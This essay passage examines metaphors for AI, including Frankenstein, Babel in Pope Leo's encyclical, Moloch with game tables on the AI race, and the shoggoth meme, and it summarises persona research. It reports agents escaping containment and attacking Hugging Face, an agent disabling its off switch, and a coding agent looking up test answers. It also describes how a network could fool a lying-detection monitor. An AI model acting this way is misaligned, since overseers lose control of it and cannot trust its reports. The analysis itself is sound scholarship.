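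Pandora's jar is a good image for things that people can't take back. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't get the copies back. A published training method can't be taken back either. But a company that runs a model only on its own computers can still withdraw it, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. People who say that AI as a whole is "out of the box" ignore this difference, and may give up on recalls that are still possible.

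The Prometheus story is much less accurate about who makes AI. Prometheus acts alone, whereas a large model depends on investors, chip factories, staff and the millions of people who wrote its training text. The theft is also different, because Prometheus takes fire from the gods and gives it to people for free, while AI companies have used people's writing, often without asking, and sell access to the result. A reader who pictures a single inventor will look for one person to praise or punish, and will have little to say about a board of directors or a regulator.

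Fire also has no goals, yet a forest fire can destroy a town. AI could likewise be dangerous without being alive, so it doesn't matter here whether Andreessen is right that AI is no more going to come alive than a toaster is. An AI agent adds a further difficulty because, unlike a fire that meets a firebreak, it may change its plan when somebody puts an obstacle in its way. The agent in the earlier shutdown example had a reason to disable its off switch as soon as it knew the switch was there.

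Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein*, subtitled *The Modern Prometheus*, adds to the Greek story an inventor, Victor, who makes a creature that can think and runs away from it on the first night. The creature learns to speak by spying on a family through a crack in a wall. It reads *Paradise Lost* and sees itself in both Adam and Satan. Barthelmess and Furbach trace the creature's later murders to Victor's refusal to make it a partner.

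Victor begins making a companion for the creature but tears her apart before she is finished, because he fears that the pair would have children whose descendants might endanger the whole human race. Later, he refuses to tell the explorer who rescued him how he made the creature. Victor thus stops work on a more dangerous project and keeps dangerous knowledge to himself, two things that people ask of AI developers today. Neither helps with the creature already at large, which kills his friend and his bride in revenge.

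*Frankenstein* illustrates developers' responsibility better than the Prometheus myth does, because Victor's worst failures come after the creature is alive. Developers likewise have duties after releasing a model, such as monitoring what it does and fixing what goes wrong. But the novel is a poor guide to the remedy. Victor's creature needed company and affection, whereas the coding agent that learned to look up test answers needed better tests, since affection from its developers would not have prevented the behavior.

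### A tower and a wall

In chapter 11 of Genesis, all people speak one language. They settle on a plain, learn to bake bricks, and decide to build a city and a tower with its top in the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves and to avoid being scattered across the earth. God comes down to look and observes that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them, so he confuses their language and scatters them, and they stop building.

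Pope Leo XIV used this story in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers. The new letter came out ten days later and is about 43,000 words long.

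In paragraph 7, Leo writes that Babel "reveals the limits of any effort that, however grandiose, arises from self-affirmation" and gives up human dignity for efficiency. Del Brocco (2026), in *In ‘Magnifica Humanitas,’ Pope Leo proposes synodality to the whole world*, takes the tower to represent a civilization that concentrates power, relies only on itself and trusts in technical mastery. Leo contrasts Babel with the biblical story of Nehemiah, an official at the Persian court who goes to Jerusalem and finds its walls in ruins. Nehemiah gets the people to rebuild them piece by piece, with many families repairing the part nearest their own house. Leo wants readers to treat AI as that kind of shared work and to work on "the construction site of our time" themselves. The Vatican's short summary, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas*, ends with the question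 of which of the two building sites we want to help with.

The contrast makes some risks easy to see. One is concentrated power. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports Leo's warning that a small number of actors hold the data, the computing power and the influence over regulation. Another is that people become data points, particularly when an AI system helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public service. Similarly, in an old Jewish legend about Babel, nobody took any notice when a worker fell from the tower, but the builders sat down and wept when a brick fell.

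Leo's most original use of the idea concerns uniformity. In paragraph 107, in the chapter on AI, he writes that giving machines good morals is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". Those who control the systems would impose their own moral vision, and it would become the "invisible infrastructure" of everything the systems do. He asks for open discussion of the ethical frameworks that developers use, and for political involvement that can slow things down. This is a fair criticism of a lot of alignment research, which studies how to give a system the intended values but not who chooses them. A model that refuses, advises and summarizes the same way for every user is about as close as anybody has come to the one language of Genesis.

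In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom praises this paragraph but considers it very likely that an AI system, probably Anthropic's Claude, wrote large parts of the encyclical. If he is right, an AI company's model helped write the pope's warning about companies whose models shape what everyone thinks.

Babel is a poor picture of the AI race in one respect, which is that its builders work together. They share a language and a plan, and God stops them by confusing their language so that they can't cooperate. AI developers are rivals who already find it hard to cooperate, and confusing their languages would make an agreement to slow down even less likely. So the image suits the power of one company, or of a few companies with the same outlook, better than it suits competition between developers.

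### What the tower can't do

A tower can collapse, but it can't act on its own, and its builders know how they put it together. Leo himself describes AI differently in paragraph 98. He writes that current systems are more "cultivated" than "built", since developers set up a framework in which the intelligence "grows", and that even the developers have only a limited understanding of how it works. This accurately describes training, and it raises the question of what happens if the system that grows is not what its developers wanted.

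Leo hardly takes up that question. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) complains that he never discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of mental work, or the catastrophes that leading scientists fear from it. The Vatican had discussed both in *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025). Benanti, one of the Vatican's own advisers, has been blunter. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he calls the prospect of building uncontrollable systems "morally unacceptable" and says nobody should develop superintelligence without clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

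Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has written a lot about AI risk, looks for the reason in paragraph 99. There Leo writes that AI systems merely imitate some functions of human intelligence, that they have no body, experiences or conscience, and that they don't understand what they produce. Haggstrom suspects that someone who believes this will easily assume that AI can never seriously challenge humanity. He also objects to the paragraph's description of machine learning as "a form of statistical adaptation". He points out that brains consist of atoms bumping into one another, so being made of simple parts can't rule out intelligence. He grants that the pope, unlike most critics of AI, can answer that people also have souls.

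The danger of AI doesn't depend on who wins that argument. As a reader who replied to Benanti pointed out, even if people have souls and machines don't, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so we can't infer from this difference what machines will never be able to do. Leo accepts that AI systems often surpass people in speed and computing capacity, and an agent can get around its safeguards without an inner life.

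Some readers defend the omission. One who commented on Transformer's article thought it was unclear whether AI progress would continue or level off, and feared that warnings many people consider exaggerated could backfire. This argument has some merit, since popes write encyclicals to last, and Leo himself says that statements about AI quickly go out of date. But an AI system can escape control without being a superintelligence, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face two months after the encyclical appeared.

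The image of Babel doesn't explain the omission either. In Genesis, God steps in because the builders might succeed at anything they try, so the story would work very well for a pope who wanted to write about superintelligence.

In *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, Levin gives Leo more credit. He reads the call for AI to be "disarmed" as a rejection of arms-race thinking in general as well as of war, and as direct support for international work on AI safety. Leo does call it imperative to set up a shared international framework to curb the technological arms race. A slower pace would help with both kinds of danger, whichever the pope had in mind. He also insists that no one may leave lethal decisions to a machine. These demands give officials more to act on than the story of Prometheus does, although another of Transformer's readers wanted the firmer demand that no advanced model go on sale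 before independent testers have examined it.

Any such framework faces a difficulty that Nehemiah's project also had, which is that a wall keeps enemies out only if every stretch is sound. In the Bible's list of builders, the nobles of Tekoa refused to work, but the town's ordinary people repaired a second stretch as well as their own. Willing neighbours can make up for those who refuse to work on a wall, but one AI developer's extra care does not make up for another's carelessness, and it may push the careful developer out of the market.

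### The god that may not have been one

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, named this problem Moloch. In the Hebrew Bible, God forbids the Israelites to give their children to Moloch, and King Josiah later ruins the place outside Jerusalem where parents had burned children. Moloch may never have been a god, though scholars disagree. In 1935 the biblical scholar Otto Eissfeldt argued from Carthaginian inscriptions that the word meant a type of sacrifice, and that later readers mistook it for the name of a god who received the children.

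Alexander did the same thing deliberately. He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch stands for money, machinery and war. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) asks who keeps a system going when everybody in it hates it. Ginsberg's answer is Moloch. Alexander thinks that describing the system as an agent makes it more obvious that it isn't one, as the excerpts in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* show.

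He writes about what he calls multipolar traps. People compete for something, and one of them gains an advantage by giving up something else of value. The others have to give it up too or fall behind. In the end, their relative positions are the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm could earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1, so they all earn nothing. Then they all install filters at $300 a month and make $700 each. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own pollution, so he makes $999 while the others make $699. Every other farmer has the same incentive to switch off his filter.

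The software engineer Goedecke ranks the essay among the most influential pieces of writing for AI researchers this century. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark repeatedly brought up Moloch in a podcast about the call to slow down AI development, and one listener, Arkimedz, wrote *Understanding Moloch* (2023) to work out what he meant.

### Why each developer races

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between slowing down to make their systems safer and racing to release them. The table shows how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

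| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it A's dominant choice. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down. This can happen even if neither is greedy or reckless and each sincerely wishes that both would slow down.

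A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each developer still does better by breaking it, but an enforceable agreement does. If racing brings a certain penalty of 2, A gets 2 by racing against a slow rival, compared with 3 for slowing down, and −1 by racing against a fast one, compared with 0. A then does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. Any penalty above 1 is enough if inspectors catch every violation. As in the shutdown example, the penalty has to grow as the chance of being caught falls, so if inspectors catch only one violation in ten, it has to be above 10. An agreement to slow down therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can see what a developer is doing.

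Developers can sometimes agree to slow down without an enforcer if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two developers choose once a year, and each slows down only as long as the other always has. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Cheating brings no expected net gain if, each year, the race has at least a one-in-three chance of continuing into the next. But if the first company to build a superintelligence wins for good, the other can't punish it afterwards. People who believe the race will end this way therefore have an extra reason not to slow down.

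The argument depends on the numbers, and people can reasonably dispute them. A badly controlled superintelligence would presumably harm the company that built it too. If that risk lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, A prefers to slow down when B does. Both slowing down is then stable, but so is both racing, since a company that slows down alone still gets 0 instead of 1. In this case the developers need confidence in each other, and punishment matters less. Anyone who takes the danger to everybody seriously should think the real situation is closer to this version than to the first.

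The blog Nintil makes a different objection, that Alexander assumes completely selfish behaviour and that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. If A values B's outcome at 5% of its own, A gets 3.15 when both slow down, but still gets 4 by racing alone. A would have to give B's outcome more than a third of the weight of its own before slowing down became better. If racing alone gave A only 3.1, 5% would be enough, provided that A trusted B to slow down as well. A little concern for others can therefore be enough when there is little to gain by racing alone, but in a race for an enormously valuable technology there is a lot to gain.

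### The pacing debate of 2026

A change in Anthropic's safety rules shows how the trap works in practice. The company used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge in a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the table, a developer that pauses while its rival races gets 0, and Anthropic was declining to accept that outcome. The change makes sense for one company acting alone, but it means that the promise no longer applies in a close race, when each company is most tempted to take risks.

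In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that the evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to without waiting for others, that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match this commitment, and that Elon Musk agreed with Amodei in general. Amodei's call for everyone to slow down together is consistent with the February policy, in which Anthropic refuses to slow down alone.

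The step Anthropic took alone is the least demanding of the three, but it is useful because evaluators inside a company make it more likely that somebody notices a violation. When violations are likely to go unnoticed, penalties have to be enormous to deter them. But there is still no penalty. On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but according to the Associated Press it is voluntary. President Trump has said the country won't be "putting on brakes", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole has no need to slow down.

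Some of what happened in 2026 doesn't fit the first table. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused more after one of its agents got past a restriction on internet access. No rival had agreed to stop, so according to the table, pausing should have been the worst choice. OpenAI may have feared its own models, lawsuits, or what legislators would do next, and any of these would make slowing down worth more than 0. A company also loses much less from a pause of a few weeks than from a lasting one. The incentives are real, but they are less fixed than they appear in the table.

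### Who feeds Moloch?

Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a single power that looks after human values and is strong enough to end the competition. Goedecke also concludes that in the long run, the only way out of such traps is for one party to be in charge and enforce cooperation. A developer who believes this has a new reason to race, because someone else might build the Gardener first. A Gardener would also be the concentration of power that Leo uses Babel to warn against. The fish farmers could solve their problem without putting anyone in charge of the lake, through a law that requires filters and an inspector who checks them.

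Critics of the Moloch image usually complain that giving a demon's name to a set of human choices makes them look like fate. Alexander says the opposite in his essay, but one admirer came away from it believing that much of what is wrong with the world is nobody's fault. In a line that Goedecke quotes, Moloch offers power to anyone willing to "throw what you love most into the flames". This is a temptation, which people can refuse, but an executive who says that competition left no choice is claiming that refusal was impossible. Benanti asks scientists and the public to break what he calls "the spell of technological inevitability".

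The table shows why racing is advantageous under given rules, but the people who race have a good deal of influence over those rules, since they decide whether to admit inspectors, when to release a model and what to ask of legislators. This suggests a way to check the excuse that they are trapped. A trapped developer gets 1 now and would get 3 under an agreement that bound everyone, so it should want such an agreement. It may have good reasons to reject a particular draft, for example because the draft leaves out foreign competitors. But if it opposes every binding agreement, including those that would hold its rivals to the same terms, it is racing because it prefers to.

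## Does it help to describe AI as a demon or a shoggoth?

In the same year that Scott Alexander named competition after Moloch, Elon Musk compared AI itself to a demon. The head of MIT's department of aeronautics and astronautics was interviewing him on stage (*Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014*). Most of the audience's questions were about space travel, according to a report quoted in *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event* (Payne, 2014), but one person asked about AI. Musk answered that it was probably our biggest existential threat and that he increasingly favoured regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said. In the transcript published by Salon (2014), he then mentions the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon.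 The audience laughs when Musk says it "doesn't work out".

The joke is about the man with the pentagram, who trusts a safeguard he has never tested against the demon it is supposed to hold. That part of the comparison applies well to AI, as OpenAI showed when it failed to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Researchers mostly responded to the image of the demon. Rodney Brooks, founder of Rethink Robotics, insisted in November 2014 that AI is a tool and not a threat (Euronews, 2015). According to Motherboard, he was arguing against the fear of a robot that understands what people are and wants to destroy them. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as saying that the popular nightmare "equates intelligence with autonomy". He later told Inverse that Musk was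 "irresponsible, disingenuous".

Other experts took the worry more seriously. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected machines to match a typical person in most professions this century. Etzioni used his own survey against Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, pointed out that he had not addressed the book's argument.

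Etzioni's distinction is sound, since a chess program can play brilliantly without deciding anything else. But it is less reassuring now that companies market AI agents for their ability to act on their own. AI can also be dangerous without ill will, as the shutdown example showed. But people who hear AI compared to a demon will naturally answer that it isn't evil, and Musk's point about overconfidence gets lost.

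### When people mean it literally

Musk was using a figure of speech, but the writer Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental activist and Wiccan who joined the Romanian Orthodox Church, suggests that a spiritual power really is at work. Casey Shutt, a pastor in Oklahoma City, sets out the argument in Mere Orthodoxy. If Christians are right about demons, demons are always trying to draw people away from God. They will do this in the material world, and technology is the best way to get our attention. Kingsnorth therefore sees AI as a "Faust-like summoning" of something too big for us to play with. He calls the internet its nervous system and says that people build its mind by pouring their own minds into the network, whether or not they consent. That last claim is a fairly accurate description of how companies collect training text.

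In one essay, Kingsnorth says he won't try to prove anything and will ask a question instead. He starts from a feeling of living inside an inhuman system that is slowly tightening, which he describes in UnHerd's *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* He compares the system to a fishing net in a Robinson Jeffers poem, where the fish can't feel the boat drawing the net in.

Shutt finds the case largely persuasive, though he thinks nobody is likely to learn whether it is true before the end of history. As further evidence, he says that people who work on AI report nightmares and what two technology reporters call "AI vertigo", while people who develop electric cars do not. He adds that most of the common worries about AI, from students' essays to deepfakes, involve deception, and that the Bible calls the devil the father of lies.

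Neither observation favours a demon over a more ordinary explanation. Makers of electric cars have less to fear from their product because it doesn't threaten to outwit them. A machine that produces convincing text and pictures will be useful to anyone who wants to deceive, as the printing press and the telephone were. Kingsnorth's premise has a similar problem, because demons who wanted our attention could have used television. He might well agree, since he distrusts modern technological society as a whole, but then we learn little about AI in particular from his argument.

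The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who wrote *The Myth Of AI* after reading about Musk's comments, would reject the argument at the start. He thinks people have turned a tool for collaboration into an imaginary creature by calling the technology intelligent. Shutt's answer, that a spirit could use a tool with no mind of its own, is a good one, but it would work against any discovery about the machine. If engineers found the exact cause of a chatbot's threats, a believer could say that the demon was working through that cause. Believers and unbelievers would still have to check the same training data and fix the same faults.

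Christian readers also disagree about how to respond. Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* (2025) questions whether critics such as Kingsnorth have a coherent alternative. Shutt believes in demons, but he also blames the big technology companies for acting out of self-interest so far, and he allows that people could still develop AI in a way that serves God.

One of Shutt's examples is the night in 2023 when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose about its dark fantasies and urged him to leave his wife. The journalist Ezra Klein thought that Roose had wanted the chatbot to get weird and that its replies drew on our own fears about AI. A friend of Roose's in the AI industry used a different image, congratulating him on "glimpsing the shoggoth", as Farrell and Shalizi recount in *Behold the AI shoggoth*.

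### A monster with a smiling mask

H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931, follows explorers who find a ruined city in Antarctica. Aliens called the Old Ones had lived there and had made the shoggoths, huge shapeless creatures that could grow whatever limbs or eyes a job required. The Old Ones controlled them by hypnotic suggestion. Over time the shoggoths developed a will of their own, which "echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it" (quoted in Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*), and they eventually destroyed their makers.

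Lovecraft gives no motive for the revolt. In *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, the blogger hedonicescalator interprets it as more like a badly calibrated machine malfunctioning than a conscious rebellion. Long after the Old Ones are dead, the shoggoths roam the ruins, imitating their masters' voices and carving clumsy copies of their murals.

At the end of December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew two identical monsters covered in eyes. One was labeled "GPT-3", after an OpenAI language model. The other was labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and wore a small smiley face. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model with rewards based on people's scores. Tetraspace was replying to a post claiming that people couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3 and had modified it to make it understandable.

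Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, traced the image through 1,271 posts and found an earlier, shallower version of the comparison. In 2015 somebody leaked a picture from a Google program that exaggerated the patterns it detected in photographs. The picture showed a slug-like thing with too many eyes, and a Reddit user asked whether the program had created a shoggoth. This was a mere appearance match in Gentner's sense, because only the picture resembled the monster. Tetraspace later compared the shoggoth to the structure of the model and its training.

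A more detailed drawing from February 2023 explained the stages of training. An enormous mass represented the first stage, training on text from the internet. A pink human face growing out of it represented the smaller stage in which developers train the model on examples of good answers, and a yellow smiley on the end represented RLHF. Musk also posted a shoggoth that month, which had 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. By then the shoggoth also marked people as insiders. In an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023), Roose quotes an executive with a shoggoth sticker on their laptop who called it "the most important meme in A.I."

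The Lovecraft scholar S. T. Joshi, quoted by Newsio, calls the parallels between shoggoths and AI "not very exact", but some are quite good. The Old Ones built the shoggoths as servants, shaped them by suggestion without fully understanding the result, and got creatures that imitated their makers' speech. A shoggoth is a better match for a language model than a demon is, because nobody made demons to be useful.

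The drawing added the mask. Lovecraft's shoggoths mimic, but they don't hide behind a friendly face. With the mask came an idea that belongs to the image of a demon in disguise, that there is a true self behind the pleasant manner.

### Three ideas about what is behind the mask

Willison (2025) quotes Colin Fraser as saying, "Claude is fake. The Shoggoth is real." Fraser regards Claude as a character in a transcript that the user and the underlying network write together. His shoggoth is the network, which is strange but isn't plotting anything. He says its motivations, if they deserve the word, come down to producing text that the people who rate its answers will probably like.

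Other people suspect that the network is an agent with its own, possibly inscrutable, goals, and that it plays the friendly assistant only because this serves them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this view and compares the network, or shoggoth, to an actor playing Hamlet who could have the prince demand higher pay for actors. Someone who knew everything about Hamlet would not predict that demand. The comparison is imperfect because an actor has a human mind and the shoggoth might not.

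A rival account holds that there are many masks with no face behind them. It draws heavily on a 2022 essay by a writer known as Janus, who described a language model as a simulator that can produce any number of characters. To continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same promotion, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants, but the model is neither of them. On this account, it isn't the helpful assistant either. Marks and colleagues describe a similar view that compares the network to an operating system or to the laws of physics, which make people possible without using them for any purpose.

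Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose their own account, the persona selection model. They agree that a network learns a large cast of characters from human writing, but add that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In this model, the AI's behavior depends mostly on the Assistant's traits. They credit the general idea to earlier writers and leave open how much of an AI's behavior it explains.

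The accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | Given text that isn't a conversation | In a very unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|
| An alien agent | The model may still pursue its own goals | It may drop the act |
| Many masks | It continues the text in whatever voice fits | It becomes whichever character the text suggests |
| Persona selection | It mostly continues the text | It does what the Assistant would probably do |

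### Looking behind it

The first column is easy to test. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. It treated the words as part of a computer file and filled in the rest instead of writing a poem. A model with no assistant training might have done the same. They count this against the strong version of the alien view, because a network with goals of its own should show some sign of them when nobody is asking it to be Claude. An alien could hide its goals there too, but if it never showed any sign of them, nobody could test for it.

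Researchers have also tried prompting a model to reveal a hidden self. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and stopped before naming the goal. The model filled in "making paperclips", then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer. Nothing in Claude's training would plausibly reward making paperclips. The network was probably writing the part of an AI with a secret goal and used the most famous example. Klein explains Sydney the same way. Such a confession is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do, although a model that acted on the part could still cause harm.

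Models also make mistakes that an alien would have little reason to make. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be warm and conversational. But nobody trained it to say it wears a blazer, a claim that a character assembled from human writing might well make.

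Interpretability research, which examines the activity inside a network, gives more direct evidence. One method breaks that activity down into thousands of separate patterns, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. Some patterns are active when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people, and artificially strengthening one of them makes the assistant sarcastic or secretive itself. Lu and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues summarize, found a direction in the network's activity that runs from assistant-like characters to very different ones. The same direction exists before the model is trained as an assistant, when it distinguishes helpful, professional people in ordinary text. Pushing a model away from the assistant end makes it respond as if it had forgotten that it is an AI assistant.

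This supports persona selection over the idea that all the masks are equal, since one region has become the default. But Lu and colleagues also found that emotional conversations could make a model drift away from that default and behave less like an assistant. Marks and colleagues point out a bias in the method. Patterns learned from human text may be the easiest for people to recognize, so researchers could be missing the strange ones.

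The result of a coin-toss test is harder for every account to explain. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice saying that a coin toss would decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 got. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message ended just before the result of the toss, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias held across 50 versions of the message, including ones that swapped the two sides of the coin. Before its assistant training, the network gave the two sides roughly even odds.

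The user was tossing the coin, and the model was writing the user's words. A pure simulator should have predicted a fair toss, so something in the network was favouring the outcome Claude prefers. This fits the alien view in one way, because a preference appeared outside the character's own lines, but the preference was still Claude's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, and also that the network itself may have taken on those preferences. A better test would use outcomes to which Claude is indifferent. If a model still consistently favoured one of them, and neither its training text nor a habit such as preferring the word "heads" could explain it, that would look more like something other than Claude behind the mask.

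Marks and colleagues don't think these results settle the matter, and they give a good reason to keep taking the alien view seriously. Programs have learned to play chess and Go far better than people from reward alone, starting from random settings and with no human games to copy. Their pursuit of winning can't have come from a character in a book. Developers are now training language models by reward on a much larger scale, which gives the same kind of goal-seeking more opportunity to develop. Marks and colleagues say that persona selection didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when this training grew a lot, but they base this on impression rather than measurement.

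They also describe how an AI could deceive people without any of the characters it plays lying. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would be telling the truth. A monitor that looked inside the network for lying might catch Alice but would probably miss the switch. Anyone searching for a deceitful true self would miss it too, because the deception comes from a simple mechanism that chooses between two honest characters.

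### Grown, but not summoned

Both images convey that the people who build these systems don't fully understand them. Developers grow a network more than they design it, as Pope Leo also observed, so they can't learn how it will behave from a plan. The shoggoth adds a useful warning against judging a model by how politely it converses. Testers who heed that warning will examine the model outside ordinary conversation, as Marks and colleagues did with the cats and the coin.

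The drawing's tiny smiley understates how much the friendly layer affects what a model does. Its size seems to fit one study that Marks and colleagues cite, in which under 1% of the patterns inside a model were new after the assistant training, but a small change in which character a network plays can alter nearly everything it does. After training on insecure computer code, for instance, some models express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The coin test also suggests that the friendly layer is more than a mask, since a mask shouldn't affect what a model does when the mask is off.

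Musk's image of summoning a demon is the more misleading of the two, because a demon exists before anyone summons it, whereas an untrained network is a set of random numbers with nothing in it to call up. The image fits the use of a finished model better, since a user who starts a sinister story can bring out a sinister character, though that character still comes from things people have written. Someone who believes the demon was there all along can only decide whether to let it in or drive it out, but developers can change the text a model is trained on, how its outputs are scored and how it is tested.

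Farrell and Shalizi argue that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of markets and bureaucracies. These are also vast and impersonal, and they turn the knowledge of millions of people into something usable. A reader of Language Log objected that a market would vanish if humanity did, but the kind of AI people fear would not. The objection is right about the worst case. For the systems that exist now, the comparison has the advantage that it doesn't encourage people to blame failures on an evil spirit inside the machine.

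Describing an AI as possessed would excuse its developer. In the stories Musk had in mind, the man with the pentagram brings the trouble on himself, but a possessed person is a victim of something from outside. If people say that a spirit got into a chatbot, they have no reason to ask who trained it or who decided it was ready for the public. Cuenco (2026) uses Lovecraft to return attention to those people by comparing Silicon Valley to the cultists who work to wake the monsters, though the comparison assigns them motives that he doesn't establish.

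*At the Mountains of Madness* would have given him a better comparison than the cults. In it, the Old Ones, who made the shoggoths, had a warning in an early revolt. They put it down and later went back to breeding shoggoths, which grew larger and cleverer than before.

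## Is fear of AI catastrophe a religion in disguise?

Critics often say that people who fear AI could wipe out humanity have reinvented the biblical end of the world. Marc Andreessen calls their belief a cult. Scholars of religion noticed a resemblance to religious belief well before he did, but first in people who expected machines to save them.

### Heaven in a computer

The religion scholar Robert Geraci named the pattern Apocalyptic AI. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) writes that believers in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found all of this in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both complain that human brains learn slowly and then die, and predict that computers will improve exponentially until machines far surpass people.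 They expect people to then copy their minds into machines and live forever as software, and the machines to eventually spread through the universe and turn it into one enormous mind.

Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that even the order of events is similar. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces this world with a new one. Moravec likewise expects people to enjoy a comfortable, Eden-like life on earth, provided by robots, before they leave their bodies behind.

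These hopes have had practical effects. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, credits lobbying by Kurzweil and others with getting the US Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. He leaves open whether the predictions in such books are accurate, but wants the public to debate the books' religious side either way.

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied hope and fear together. At a conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death, she heard a speaker call for redesigning people to suffer less. When she said that the group's search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, the members firmly denied it.

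Singler's example of despair comes from the forum LessWrong. In 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish anyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it, perhaps by tormenting copies of them forever. People call this Roko's basilisk, after the monster that kills whoever looks at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned the topic and said the post had done some readers psychological harm. Roko's idea reminded other members of the God they had heard about in Sunday school. In Geraci and Robinson's summary, Singler thinks anxiety is at the root of both the hope and the despair.

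The basilisk isn't typical of what people fear about AI, though. Researchers who worry about misalignment don't expect a machine to judge anyone, and the agent in the shutdown example disables its off switch without regard to what anyone deserves.

### How well the pattern fits

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, makes the most detailed comparison. Thelot divides the typical end-of-the-world story into six stages and matches each to part of the AI story. The flawed world is one in which people have weak bodies and limited minds. The prophecy is of superintelligence, the time of trials is mass unemployment, and the threat to humanity's survival is a misaligned AI. The higher power that rescues everyone is the technologist who solves alignment, and the utopia is an age of abundance.

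Optimism about AI can sound religious too. In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns quotes Sam Altman announcing an "intelligence age" and Dario Amodei writing that AI only gets humanity more quickly to where it was already headed. She reads Marc Andreessen's repeated "We believe" as a creed. The National Catholic Reporter also reports that language in Silicon Valley is becoming more religious, both in predictions of destruction and in hopes of merging with machines.

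| Shared feature | In hopes for AI | In fears of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A turning point is near | The intelligence age is beginning | Superintelligence may be only years away |
| Salvation or ruin | People live forever as software | Humanity dies out |
| A godlike mind | It answers every question and fills the universe | Nobody can outwit or stop it |
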